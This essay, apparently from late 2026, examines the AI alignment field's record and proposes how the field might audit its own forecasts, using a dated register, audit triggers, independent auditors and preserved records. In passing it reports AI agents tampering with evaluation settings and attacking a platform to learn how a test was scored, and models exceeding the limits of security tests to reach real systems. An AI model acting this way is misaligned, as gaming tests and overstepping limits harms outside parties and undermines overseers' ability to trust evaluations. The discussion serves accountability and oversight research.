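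The Brier score is a poor tool for judging forecasts of rare disasters. If a year passes without a catastrophe, a forecaster who gave it a 1 percent chance scores 0.0001, and one who gave it 10 percent scores 0.01. Both scores look excellent, although the second forecaster thought the danger was ten times as great. To distinguish between them, an auditor has to ask what each expects to happen before a catastrophe, such as an AI system evading its developers' controls, and score those forecasts instead.

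## Examining the alignment field's plans, employers and dissent

Besides making forecasts about AI, many alignment researchers expected for years that their own work would do more for safety than for capabilities (what AI systems can do). If they were wrong, they helped bring on the danger they were trying to prevent.

Richard Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and has since left both. His 2026 series of posts, *What just happened?*, describes the field's plan as "differentially advancing alignment over capabilities", or learning to control AI faster than anyone learned to make it powerful. He argues that people who held this aim did more than almost anyone else to speed AI up. He isn't sure that this was bad for the world, but he thinks people who keep achieving the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power, and neither can a community that fails to hold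 them to account.

### How safety research came to build products

Much of OpenAI's safety work went into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike saw RLHF as a step towards supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors. Ngo thinks that RLHF made language models far more useful, but that the next step towards such supervision mostly never followed. OpenAI's testers preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had only copied good examples.

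Safety also became an argument for larger models. Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model capable enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values. He later led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips. Other researchers worked on WebGPT, which could search the internet, partly because they thought a model that looked things up would be more honest. One of them described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT then drew many billions of dollars into AI.

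The pattern spread as people changed employers. Irving moved to DeepMind, where few people took language models seriously, and in 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on DeepMind's first large language model. He then led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. DeepMind presented Sparrow as alignment research, and it became important for the company's later products. Amodei left to help found Anthropic. Nobody had yet built an assistant that needed aligning when Anthropic, in its first paper, described building a general assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly".

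Many researchers defended such work by citing an "overhang", a stock of unused potential such as cheap chips not yet used to train a large model. They argued that if careful people held back, somebody might later use it all at once, so steady progress was safer than a sudden jump. This argument can hold if something else limits how far AI can go in the meantime. But Ngo noticed that people also used it to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that some other input would remain scarce. The last candidate for that scarce input was hardware, but investment in AI made up 39 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

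Ngo blames motivated reasoning. A researcher who wants an exciting job can nearly always imagine a future in which taking it helps. He also blames people's reluctance to criticise the powerful, including his own. He once voted down a post criticising the field's closeness to AI companies, because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He also remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing that faster progress would reduce the overhang of chips. Ngo accepted this argument until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

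The sequence of events is well supported, but the motives are harder to establish. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example conversations instead. The testers' preference for the smaller model is evidence against his view, but weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI had trained that model to please people like them. Ngo relies heavily on memory, and he didn't show the series to most of the people in it before publishing. He has since withdrawn a claim about Amodei. He now works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is, and admits that his account favours his own subject.

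### Whether anyone could have done better

One reader suggested that researchers need not have deceived themselves, because capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while models were weak. If 100 researchers split their time equally between the two, and an hour spent on capabilities yields ten times as much progress, capabilities will pull far ahead even when every researcher is sincere. The results alone therefore can't prove bad faith. An auditor would need to find out when researchers noticed the imbalance and whether they changed what they worked on.

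Another reply, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?*, accepts several of Ngo's criticisms but looks for a better plan at each stage and finds no clear alternative to relying on Anthropic. The obvious candidate is a joint promise by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to pause, but their separate promises had different triggers. OpenAI's charter said it would stop competing with a safety-minded rival that was close to general AI, typically one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Google DeepMind could count the existence of similar rival models as a reason to release its own. Other companies were also close behind. In July 2024 Meta's best model was one point behind Anthropic's on an index of capabilities, and a year later xAI had caught up with one of OpenAI's leading models.

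This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the field could have stopped the race, but it doesn't excuse the silence. Nobody needs a treaty to disagree with an employer in public or to keep a dangerous idea private. Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, wrote in reply to Ngo that in early 2023 his colleagues discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their reasoning, and chose not to publish or pursue them. Researchers who held back in this way lost influence to those who didn't. Kulveit's colleagues got almost no credit for their restraint and had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though their funding has grown since 2026.

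Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to supervise AI on work people can't easily check, accepted much of the history but objected that Ngo took the benefits to be close to zero. Today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They write out much of their reasoning in words people can read, and they can help with research that has no simple right answer. Marks thinks all of this could have gone worse, and that past safety work deserves some of the credit.

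Ngo replied that much of the good news was luck and that nobody can reliably judge what would have happened otherwise. By the same reasoning, he can't show that the field did more harm than good, as he conceded when another reader pressed him. He relies instead on how convenient the arguments were. For example, Christiano's retrospective defence of RLHF did not at first mention ChatGPT. A reader weakened this evidence by pointing out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of OpenAI, had praised an early RLHF paper, though mainly for measuring how the method breaks down when developers push it too far. Still, Ngo said the praise moved him towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

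Wei Dai, who had criticised MIRI when most of the field supported it, thought Ngo was too kind to its early members. Around 2013, MIRI planned to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. Dai found no clear retraction of this plan until much later, and concluded that a larger grant to MIRI in 2016 would have paid for it. Ngo answered that the plan failed gracefully, because its first step was theory and MIRI never got past it. MIRI therefore did less harm, but Dai's example still weakens Ngo's explanation. MIRI had no product to sell and little prestige to protect, yet its researchers also concluded that they should build the dangerous thing themselves, so commercial incentives can't fully explain this kind of mistake.

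Some of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. One reader compared the present with a world in which the alignment field had never existed, and thought the field had clearly helped. Others compared it with a world in which the field's members had done only safety research, and judged the record much worse. Both judgments can be right, but the second comparison is fairer for people who promised to put alignment first. Some of them now argue that it is good for careful people to hold power over AI. An auditor should judge that claim separately, after checking when they began to make it.

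### The safety plan of 2024

*Have we already lost?* (2026), three posts from April, covers two years and is easier to check than Ngo's series, which covers a decade. Its author helped write the original proposal for responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to stop developing or releasing models if tests reveal dangers they can't handle. The plan had three steps: gain time, get useful research out of AI that is powerful but still controllable, and use that research to solve the remaining problems. People had thought least about the last step, and many hoped to "wing it".

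| Part of the plan | State in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies promise to pause when tests show danger | Rivals wrote weaker policies than Anthropic's, and Anthropic later loosened its own |
| Support Anthropic as a place for research and a source of influence | Its models rival OpenAI's although it has less computing power, but much of the field now depends on it |
| Expand the testing of models | Many results still seem to match real behaviour, though models increasingly recognise tests |
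| Develop practical ways to align and control current models | These have kept working at higher levels of ability than some expected |
| Prepare ambitious research for AI to take over later | No large payoff yet |

The voluntary promises failed, fairly predictably, because a company that pauses alone loses customers and staff while its rivals carry on. If each company may also treat its rivals' models as a reason to release its own, one careless release can give all the others an excuse. *Have we already lost?* adds two setbacks from outside the field. AI progress was fast enough that nobody could rule out nearly full automation of programming by 2028, and the US administration opposed AI safety work and had antagonised the allies whose cooperation a treaty would need.

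*Have we already lost?* still answered no. Most people don't want a misaligned AI to kill them, American voters distrust the technology, and government safety institutes have survived. Officials can now see concrete dangers, such as a model that Anthropic withheld because it was so good at finding security holes. The author was also encouraged by the absence of any deliberate sabotage inside AI companies.

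That last hope needs revising because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI said that five agents also changed evaluation settings on its research computers. Agents that tamper with a test to learn its scoring are not necessarily pursuing a lasting plan against their developers, but an auditor can no longer write that nothing of the kind has happened.

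Another weakness of the review is that it reconstructs the 2024 plan from one participant's understanding two years later. A reader objected that only the organisations around the Constellation research centre held this plan, and that others had deliberately maintained different ones. Grant proposals and strategy documents from 2024 would show how many people had relied on it.

### Salaries, grants and shares

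Anthropic was already the largest employer of AI safety talent in 2024. By 2026 it employed more than half of that talent, weighted by skill, according to *Have we already lost?*. This is an informed impression, with no published count to support it. A reader pointed to the many safety organisations outside the company, but most of the experienced people could still work at Anthropic.

Safety researchers can also be a small minority of the staff at a company that employs a large share of their field. In 2023, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put OpenAI's scalable alignment team at about seven of the company's roughly 400 staff. A company can replace seven researchers more easily than those researchers can find another employer with equally advanced models to study.

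Access to large models is one of the best reasons to work inside an AI company. Many worrying behaviours don't appear in small models, so outsiders may be unable to study them. Marks adds that company researchers learn how training works in practice and can get simple safety measures into real products. He says Anthropic's leaders generally respond to good arguments, though he admits they might have fooled him. But he doubts that safety-minded staff give the field much political leverage, and he expects that leverage to shrink as AI takes over more of the research. He also considers METR, Redwood Research and government institutes good places to work, and advises people to discuss job offers with someone outside the AI companies.

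Researchers with inside access have to keep some of their work secret. Marks now publishes less than he used to. Some of his work is too routine to publish, and some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models. Publishing some of it would also help competitors, so he would have to argue for it with colleagues who care more about the commercial race. Commercial interests have therefore helped determine which research appears in the public literature.

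Outside the companies, much of the money has come from Open Philanthropy. Ngo reports that in 2017 the foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI in exchange for a board seat, almost $10 million to university groups and $3.75 million to MIRI. The foundation disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Christiano, advised it and shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who took the board seat and was engaged to Amodei's sister. This disclosure let readers judge the grant, but applicants still had few other funders. A commenter on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* complained that many influential people in the movement were financially exposed to AI companies.

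Owning shares in an AI company complicates a researcher's independence. In *ricraz's Shortform*, Ngo describes giving away about $360,000 of his own money after selling some of his OpenAI shares for the first time. Money from an AI company therefore helped pay for research outside it. A researcher who still holds shares has a harder choice. If she owns $3 million of them and persuades her employer to slow down, and the price falls by half, she loses $1.5 million.

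Non-disparagement terms forbid people to criticise a former employer and add a penalty for doing so. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to accept such terms or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left, refused to sign, and OpenAI soon dropped the terms. An auditor can't tell whether someone who says nothing is content or bound by a contract, so they have to ask to see the contract.

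Most economists with ties to finance depended on it less than alignment researchers at AI companies depend on their employers. They usually kept a university post, and their papers were not the bank's product. Central bank economists are a closer comparison because their managers could stop a paper, but the evidence that employers changed their findings is weak. Nobody has yet compared the findings of alignment researchers inside and outside AI companies in the same way, so their bias is also unproven. The two failures also differ, because most economists gave no warning of the crisis, whereas many alignment researchers warned about powerful AI and then helped to build it.

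### What happens to people who disagree

Companies can discourage dissent without firing anyone. In a reply to Ngo, a former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff described the company's early rules on discussing human extinction. When researchers were asked about it, managers steered them towards calling such talk science-fiction alarmism and then changing the subject to medicine or the climate. Relaxing the rules took months of internal argument, and the resistance came mainly from middle managers who knew little about the technology, not from senior leaders. Even when writing the reply, the former employee felt too cautious to say much about DeepMind's distrust of its rivals.

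Ngo couldn't find any public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from Christiano's time there, although he understands that Christiano opposed some of its plans internally. This misled people in the field who trusted OpenAI, because outsiders could see that a respected researcher worked there but not that he had doubts. Ngo adds that he and most of his colleagues did no better.

People who leave AI companies and then speak out have fared better than people who never joined. Kokotajlo is widely admired, but Kulveit points out that if he had been more far-sighted, he would have stayed away from OpenAI and might never have found an audience. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputes how general this pattern is, saying that in his circle a job at an AI company is a serious mark against someone. The field seems to have at least two social circles that reward opposite choices, so an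 auditor who interviews only one will misjudge the field's incentives.

Public criticism has become blunter. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, published on the field's own forum, lists three failures that it blames on OpenAI's training, including a model that flattered users so much that the company withdrew an update. Dissent on other subjects may still hurt a person's job prospects. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo says that the research organisation Resolution offered him a job and then withdrew the offer, fearing that his public political opinions would make it harder to hire others. His is the only account, and it concerns his politics more than his criticism of alignment research.

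Academic sceptics reject the whole programme. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared fear of powerful AI to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars", and alignment researchers have often been contemptuous in return. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* describes those who accept the field's arguments as "infected", and Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research, as "uninfected". These terms don't account for someone who understood the arguments and found them weak. Ngo does accept part of the sceptics' case, writing that the field treated informal arguments as far more decisive than they were.

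In February, Ngo (2026) called it a significant mistake to have pushed so hard to engage with machine learning on its own terms (*The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*). He may be right that the field lost some useful ideas by trying to look respectable. But if the field stops engaging, it will also lose the critics most likely to notice an assumption that all its members share.

Optimists inside the field are a newer kind of dissenter. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming alignment research makes no further progress. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues that models keep getting better at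 following their developers' intentions as training intensifies, and invites readers to challenge this.

Others have become only somewhat less pessimistic. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* describes a drop in pessimism because of how language models turned out, but includes a guess that only 10 to 20 percent of the work is done. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models have also been better aligned, but that the improvement has not been enough to match the higher stakes.

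If optimists leave, the field can look more worried without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers think alignment is nearly solved, and half of them find other work. The optimists' share falls from 20 percent to about 11. Inside a company the opposite can happen, because the most worried people have the strongest reason to resign. Surveying only the people who remain will give an auditor a distorted answer in both cases, so the auditor should also find the people who left and ask them why.

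## Writing the audit plan before the next failure

By the end of September 2008, it was clear that something had gone badly wrong, so the economists had a date to work back from. Alignment research has no single failure of that kind, only many smaller errors, some of which may turn out not to be errors. The event its researchers fear most, a permanent loss of human control over AI, might leave nobody to hold an inquiry. A few companies also hold much of the evidence and decide what to keep and who can see it.

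Alignment researchers therefore have to prepare an audit before they know which failure it will examine, and run it on smaller cases. They can check intermediate predictions, the forecasts for the next year or two that follow from their larger hopes and fears. They can also study near misses, in which safeguards fail without causing a catastrophe. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking.

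An audit plan needs a register of expectations, a trigger, auditors with agreed access, preserved records, a duty to reply, and a second check after a fixed time.

### The register of expectations

A register of expectations is a dated public list of what a field's members expect, with probabilities and rules for deciding who was right. Its editors could take entries from anyone. This is easy and may bring in unusual ideas, but it attracts people who enjoy forecasting, so the register won't show what the field's leading members thought. A yearly poll of a fixed sample of researchers would capture those views, although busy people may drop out.

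Editors could also base entries on claims that companies already make. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the numbered claim that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models covered. This could become an entry if Anthropic gave a number for "very unlikely" and named an observation that would count against the claim. Ajeya Cotra, who made the biological anchors estimate and now works at METR, complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims on this subject are too imprecise to verify or disprove. The poll should be the core of the register, because auditing a collective forecasting failure requires knowing what most leading members of the field believed.

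Some forecasters already keep a public record. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them in the following edition. By 2026 it had graded 69 forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48 percent if only full hits count, 57 percent if partial hits count half, and 67 percent if they count in full.

*AI predictions for 2027*, the State of AI Report's scorecard of its own forecasts, gives a reason for each verdict, so readers can dispute the questionable ones. In 2021 the report predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best existing score with a tenth of the parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The scorecard counts this as a hit, although by its own figures the model it credits had about a fifth as many parameters and a slightly lower score. The report also predicted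 that investors would put more than $100 million into dedicated alignment organisations. The scorecard counts that as a hit because Anthropic, which sells AI models, had raised up to $4 billion.

People who made none of the forecasts should therefore do the grading. The register should also record each forecast's probability, which the State of AI Report's scorecard does not. Without probabilities, nobody can check the forecasts' calibration, so a hit rate of 48 percent could be good or bad.

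A field can only score forecasts on questions that someone thought to ask. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* regrets not foreseeing that companies would routinely connect early general AI to the internet, which made old debates about how an AI might escape a sealed computer much less relevant. Its author wonders whether this is only hindsight bias. But the researcher Kaj Sotala replied that he had written about the financial incentives to release such systems in 2015 and 2018, and another reader joked that he had hidden it in chapter 22 of a book. Editors should therefore reserve a few places in the register for answers to an open question, such as "What might happen that everyone will later call obvious?"

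The entry below is invented, including its test and its probabilities, but the starting figure comes from the British tests.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | 14, recorded on 15 January 2027. Nobody may change the wording after that date. |
| Claim | In the 2027 limits test, the flagship models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI will each break a written limit in fewer than 5 of 100 runs. |
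| Definitions | The test is a set of 100 simulated hacking tasks with a simulated internet. Written instructions list the machines the model may touch. Touching any other machine breaks the limit, even if the model admits it afterwards. A flagship is the most capable model that a company sells to the public on 1 October 2027. |
| Who expects it | 60 researchers, drawn at random from authors of alignment papers in 2025–26. Their median is 80 percent, and the middle half answered between 60 and 90. |
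| Starting point | 9 of 43 runs in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of one model in 2026, under different conditions. |
| Main reason given | Developers know about the problem and can train against it. |
| Strongest dissent | 25 percent, from a researcher who expects more capable models to find more ways round their instructions. |
| Shared cause | "Training keeps pace with ability", which also underlies entries 9, 11 and 17. |
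| Who decides, and when | Three graders with no shares in the companies and no pay from them, using full transcripts, on 15 December 2027. They may not award a partial hit. |
| If the test can't go ahead | The entry is void, and the editors publish the name of any company that refused. |
| What depends on it | How funders divide money between training methods and containment, meaning ways to keep AI inside sealed systems. |
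| Second look | 15 December 2029. |

A model that recognises the test may behave better there than elsewhere, so a pass would be weak evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use, though a failure would be much harder to explain away. The rule about refusals stops a company from quietly avoiding a bad result by withholding its model.

### The trigger

Auditors can't investigate every wrong forecast, so the plan should say how many failures will start an audit. Take ten expectations that researchers held at 80 percent. If the researchers are well calibrated and the outcomes are independent, each expectation has a 20 percent chance of failing, and the number of failures follows the binomial distribution:

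$$P(k \text{ failures}) = \binom{10}{k}\, 0.2^{k}\, 0.8^{10-k}$$

The bracket counts the ways to choose which $k$ of the ten fail. Two failures are the most likely result. The probability of three or more failures is 32 percent, and the probability of five or more is 3.3 percent. With one batch of ten a year, a trigger of three failures would start a needless audit about once every three years, and a trigger of five about once every 30 years.

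A stricter audit trigger also misses more real problems. Suppose researchers give each of their ten expectations for the year an 80 percent chance of coming true, but the actual chance is only 50 percent. A trigger of three or more failures would start an audit in 95 percent of years, while a trigger of five or more would start one in only 62 percent.

In practice, 3.3 percent is too low because the failures have common causes. Suppose AI takes an unexpected turn in one year out of five, and each expectation has a 60 percent chance of failing in those years and a 10 percent chance in other years. The average chance of failure is still 20 percent (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1), so over many years the researchers are as well calibrated as before, but the failures now cluster in the surprise years. In a surprise year, the probability of five or more failures is 83 percent, which raises the overall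 probability to 17 percent.

| Failures that start an audit | False alarms, independent outcomes | False alarms, shared cause | Overconfident researchers caught, independent outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32% | 25% | 95% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 20% | 83% |
| 5 or more | 3.3% | 17% | 62% |

The shared cause makes false alarms five times as common at the strictest threshold. It makes them slightly less common at the loosest, because fewer expectations now fail in most years. If all ten expectations depended on the same fact, all ten would fail together in one year out of five, and changing the threshold would make no difference.

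Editors can reduce the problem by choosing ten entries whose failures would have different causes, or by counting failures with the same cause as one. They will then have fewer entries to count and need more years to detect overconfidence. Researchers can still learn something from a false alarm of this kind, because a surprise year can be informative even if they judged the odds correctly.

An incident can also start an audit, such as an AI system affecting outsiders without permission. This is faster than waiting for a yearly count, but auditors will hear only about incidents that somebody reports. A fixed calendar is harder for a company to influence, though the audit may come when there is little to study.

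A threshold that a company measures for itself is the weakest trigger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. When an estimate is this close to a threshold, outsiders should decide whether the company has crossed it.

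A reasonable rule would start a short review after three failures, with two people checking whether the failures had a common cause. It would start a full audit after five failures, or after any incident in which AI seriously harmed outsiders. It would also require a full audit every five years.

### The auditors and their access

The field could choose auditors from a government institute, an independent evaluator such as METR, or another discipline such as statistics. A government institute has public standing but may lose its funding or remit after an election. An independent evaluator already understands the technology. A statistician would need months to learn it but would have fewer friends in the field.

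METR's recent work for Anthropic shows how much an auditor's access matters. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models' misalignment was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

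Anthropic had the right to veto that review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. The evaluators had much more access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

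Anthropic explained that the missing information could help other developers move faster. This is a real safety concern, but a company would also want to hide such information from its competitors. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because outsiders can then judge the evaluators too. When evidence can't be published, two or three outside scientists could read it in confidence and state publicly whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

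It is harder to make evaluators independent than to give them access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access like that of employees, and said evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess. But evaluators can have other ties to a company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has.

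Gyges is right about the authority. To remedy this, companies should sign the terms before anyone knows what the auditors will investigate, and give up the right to end access during an audit. A pooled fund could pay for several audits in advance, so no donor could withdraw its money over an awkward finding. Competing companies may accept common terms, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The social ties are harder to avoid in a small field, so the chair and most of the team should come from outside it.

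### How many assessors, and how often they will agree

Competent and honest assessors will still disagree, and by more than most people expect. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) provide the best evidence in *TASTE*, a study meant to test whether AI models can judge safety research. They first needed human judgements, so they asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 AI-written research proposals, with four researchers scoring each proposal.

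Working alone, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, after which overall agreement was 49 percent. But when a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, researchers from the other pair agreed with them 68 percent of the time. Agreement reached an estimated 77 percent only when Baig and colleagues also limited the comparison to proposals that the confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

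An auditor can use the figures in this table to choose a panel size. The figures apply when assessors judge independently, each is equally likely to reach the right verdict, and the majority decides.

| Chance that each assessor is right | Panel of 3 | Panel of 5 | Panel of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 87% | 92% | 95% |
| 68% | 76% | 81% | 85% |
| 53% | 54% | 56% | 57% |

The calculation treats agreement as accuracy. Baig and colleagues could not measure accuracy because nobody knows which proposals were better. The calculation is still a rough guide. Seven assessors are enough for a clear question, and more would add little. If experts are close to guessing, no affordable panel will help, and the auditors should reword the question or report that they can't answer it.

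At 77 percent each, all seven assessors would agree on only about one question in six, and they would split four to three on about one in five. Unanimous verdicts throughout an audit report should therefore make readers suspicious, because the assessors may have deferred to one another or someone may have edited out the disagreement. Each assessor should record a verdict and a confidence level alone, then discuss the question with the others and vote again. The report should give both votes.

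Recordings of the discussions show that a larger panel could fix only some of the disagreements. About 17 percent arose because somebody had misread the proposal, a mistake that more readers would catch. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about the facts, such as how future AI will behave. More readers won't correct such an expectation if they all share it. Baig and colleagues studied only ten people, with six months to four years of experience, who spent about ten minutes on each proposal. Auditors with a week for each question may agree more often.

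### Records to preserve

Old records can reveal incidents that nobody noticed at the time. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts, including one or more that recorded a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

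If Anthropic had deleted its logs after six months, nobody would have found the January incident. And staff found it only because they were preparing to show their records to outsiders, which is a good reason to schedule an audit.

A plan should list the records that organisations must keep for, say, ten years. These should include transcripts of safety tests, strategy papers, grant proposals, drafts of forecasting models and contracts that restrict what staff may say. Public writing needs a searchable archive too. Sotala remembered also making his point about incentives in an online comment, but he couldn't find it because none of the sites he had used had a good way to search old comments.

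A central archive would be easy to search, but it would attract thieves, and companies would resist handing over their secrets. They could instead keep their own files and give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each one. This is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone alters even one letter. An auditor can later use it to check that the file is unchanged, but it doesn't help if the company loses the file or never registered it. Private messages should probably be exempt, since people who expect strangers to read everything will stop writing down their doubts.

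### The reply and the second check

Anyone the auditors criticise should have to reply in writing within a fixed time, perhaps 60 days. For each finding, they would say whether they accept it, what they will do, by when, and who is responsible. A whole field can't reply, so the auditors should address each finding to a particular company, funder or research group. Companies can accept this duty when they sign the access terms, and funders can make replying a condition of grants. Nobody can force independent researchers to answer, but the auditors can publish that they didn't reply.

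Some auditors prefer to hear the reply before they publish. This catches factual errors, but it also lets the other side press for softer wording. Publishing both versions of the review, as METR does, is a good solution. In May, METR (2026) published its original review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report together with an updated review that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make, and described the differences in an appendix. METR (2026) had done the same in March with an Anthropic report on sabotage. Readers can compare the two versions and judge whether the company corrected a mistake or pressured the reviewers into softening their wording.

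In the second check, auditors see whether people did what they promised and whether the verdicts still hold. Promises are easier to check early, while the same people are still in their posts, and verdicts are easier to check later, when there is more evidence. AI changes quickly, so auditors could check the promises after two years and the verdicts after five. The State of AI Report shows why verdicts need a second look. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded this prediction a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

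The first verdict should stand, because a forecast with a deadline is wrong if the predicted event has not happened by then. The auditors should record the later outcome beside it. New people should carry out the second check, using the original criteria, so that nobody has to defend their own earlier judgement.

### Warning signs

It is much easier to prevent a vague entry than to repair one later. One of the State of AI Report's open forecasts reads, in full, "AGI 2027." People define artificial general intelligence (AGI) in many ways, so they could dispute the verdict after almost any outcome. Vagueness led to a questionable verdict in the AI Prophecy Index, a public ledger that scores three well-known forecasters with AI-assisted assessments. The index lists as confirmed a forecast that major technology companies would reach $100 billion in yearly AI revenue by mid-2026, but the calculation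 counts the entire cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

A growing share of partial verdicts is a sign of vague wording. Eight of the State of AI Report's first 59 verdicts were partial, as were five of its latest ten. Editors can test an entry beforehand by asking two strangers to grade it against an imagined outcome and checking whether their grades match.

Researchers could also protect their record by predicting only what everyone expects. The State of AI Report avoids such forecasts because they would "score well and say nothing". Editors could accept an entry only if at least one researcher in the poll gives it less than a 50 percent chance.

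After a failure, people will want someone to blame. If an audit report criticises three prominent researchers, readers should look up their forecasts in the register. If those forecasts were close to the median, the whole field made the error and the three are scapegoats. A sign of hindsight bias is that auditors call an event foreseeable without quoting anything dated from before it. Some assessors can judge the old reasoning without knowing the outcome, at least for obscure entries, but for famous events the auditors will have to rely on the dated texts.

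Capture by funders is harder to spot, because a captured auditor may be sincere. Readers can compare how harshly the report treats its funders and other organisations, and check whether criticism of the funders shrank between drafts. A stronger test is to give a sample of the same evidence to a second team with a different source of money. Recommendations that nobody is responsible for, which weakened the reforms in economics, can be recognised by a missing name and date.

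### Whether audits punish bold research

Some researchers will object that a register rewards caution. Much of the best alignment work is speculative, and a young researcher who sees colleagues lose standing over failed predictions may choose a safe project that nobody needs.

The objection rests on confusing a bold project with a confident forecast. Suppose a researcher starts ten projects, gives each a 10 percent chance of success, and one succeeds. Her average Brier score is 0.09, which is very good. If she had told funders that each had a 60 percent chance, the same results would have given her 0.34, worse than answering 50 percent every time. The register penalises her for exaggerating, not for trying something difficult. It also penalises excessive caution. A colleague who gives ten separate disasters an 80 percent chance each, and sees one of them happen, scores 0.58.

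This answer depends on how people use the scores. A hurried funder may notice only that nine of a researcher's ten projects failed. The auditors should therefore grade each project on whether the stated odds were reasonable and whether the researcher stopped when her own stopping conditions were met, never on whether the project worked. They should publish results for the whole group and release individual scores only with the researcher's consent.

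A junior researcher may still not want to enter a forecast of 5 percent beside a famous colleague's 80 percent, particularly if that colleague reviews grant applications. The editors could let her use a pseudonym and decide later whether to reveal her name. Without that protection, the register may lose the dissenting forecasts that an audit of a collective failure needs most.
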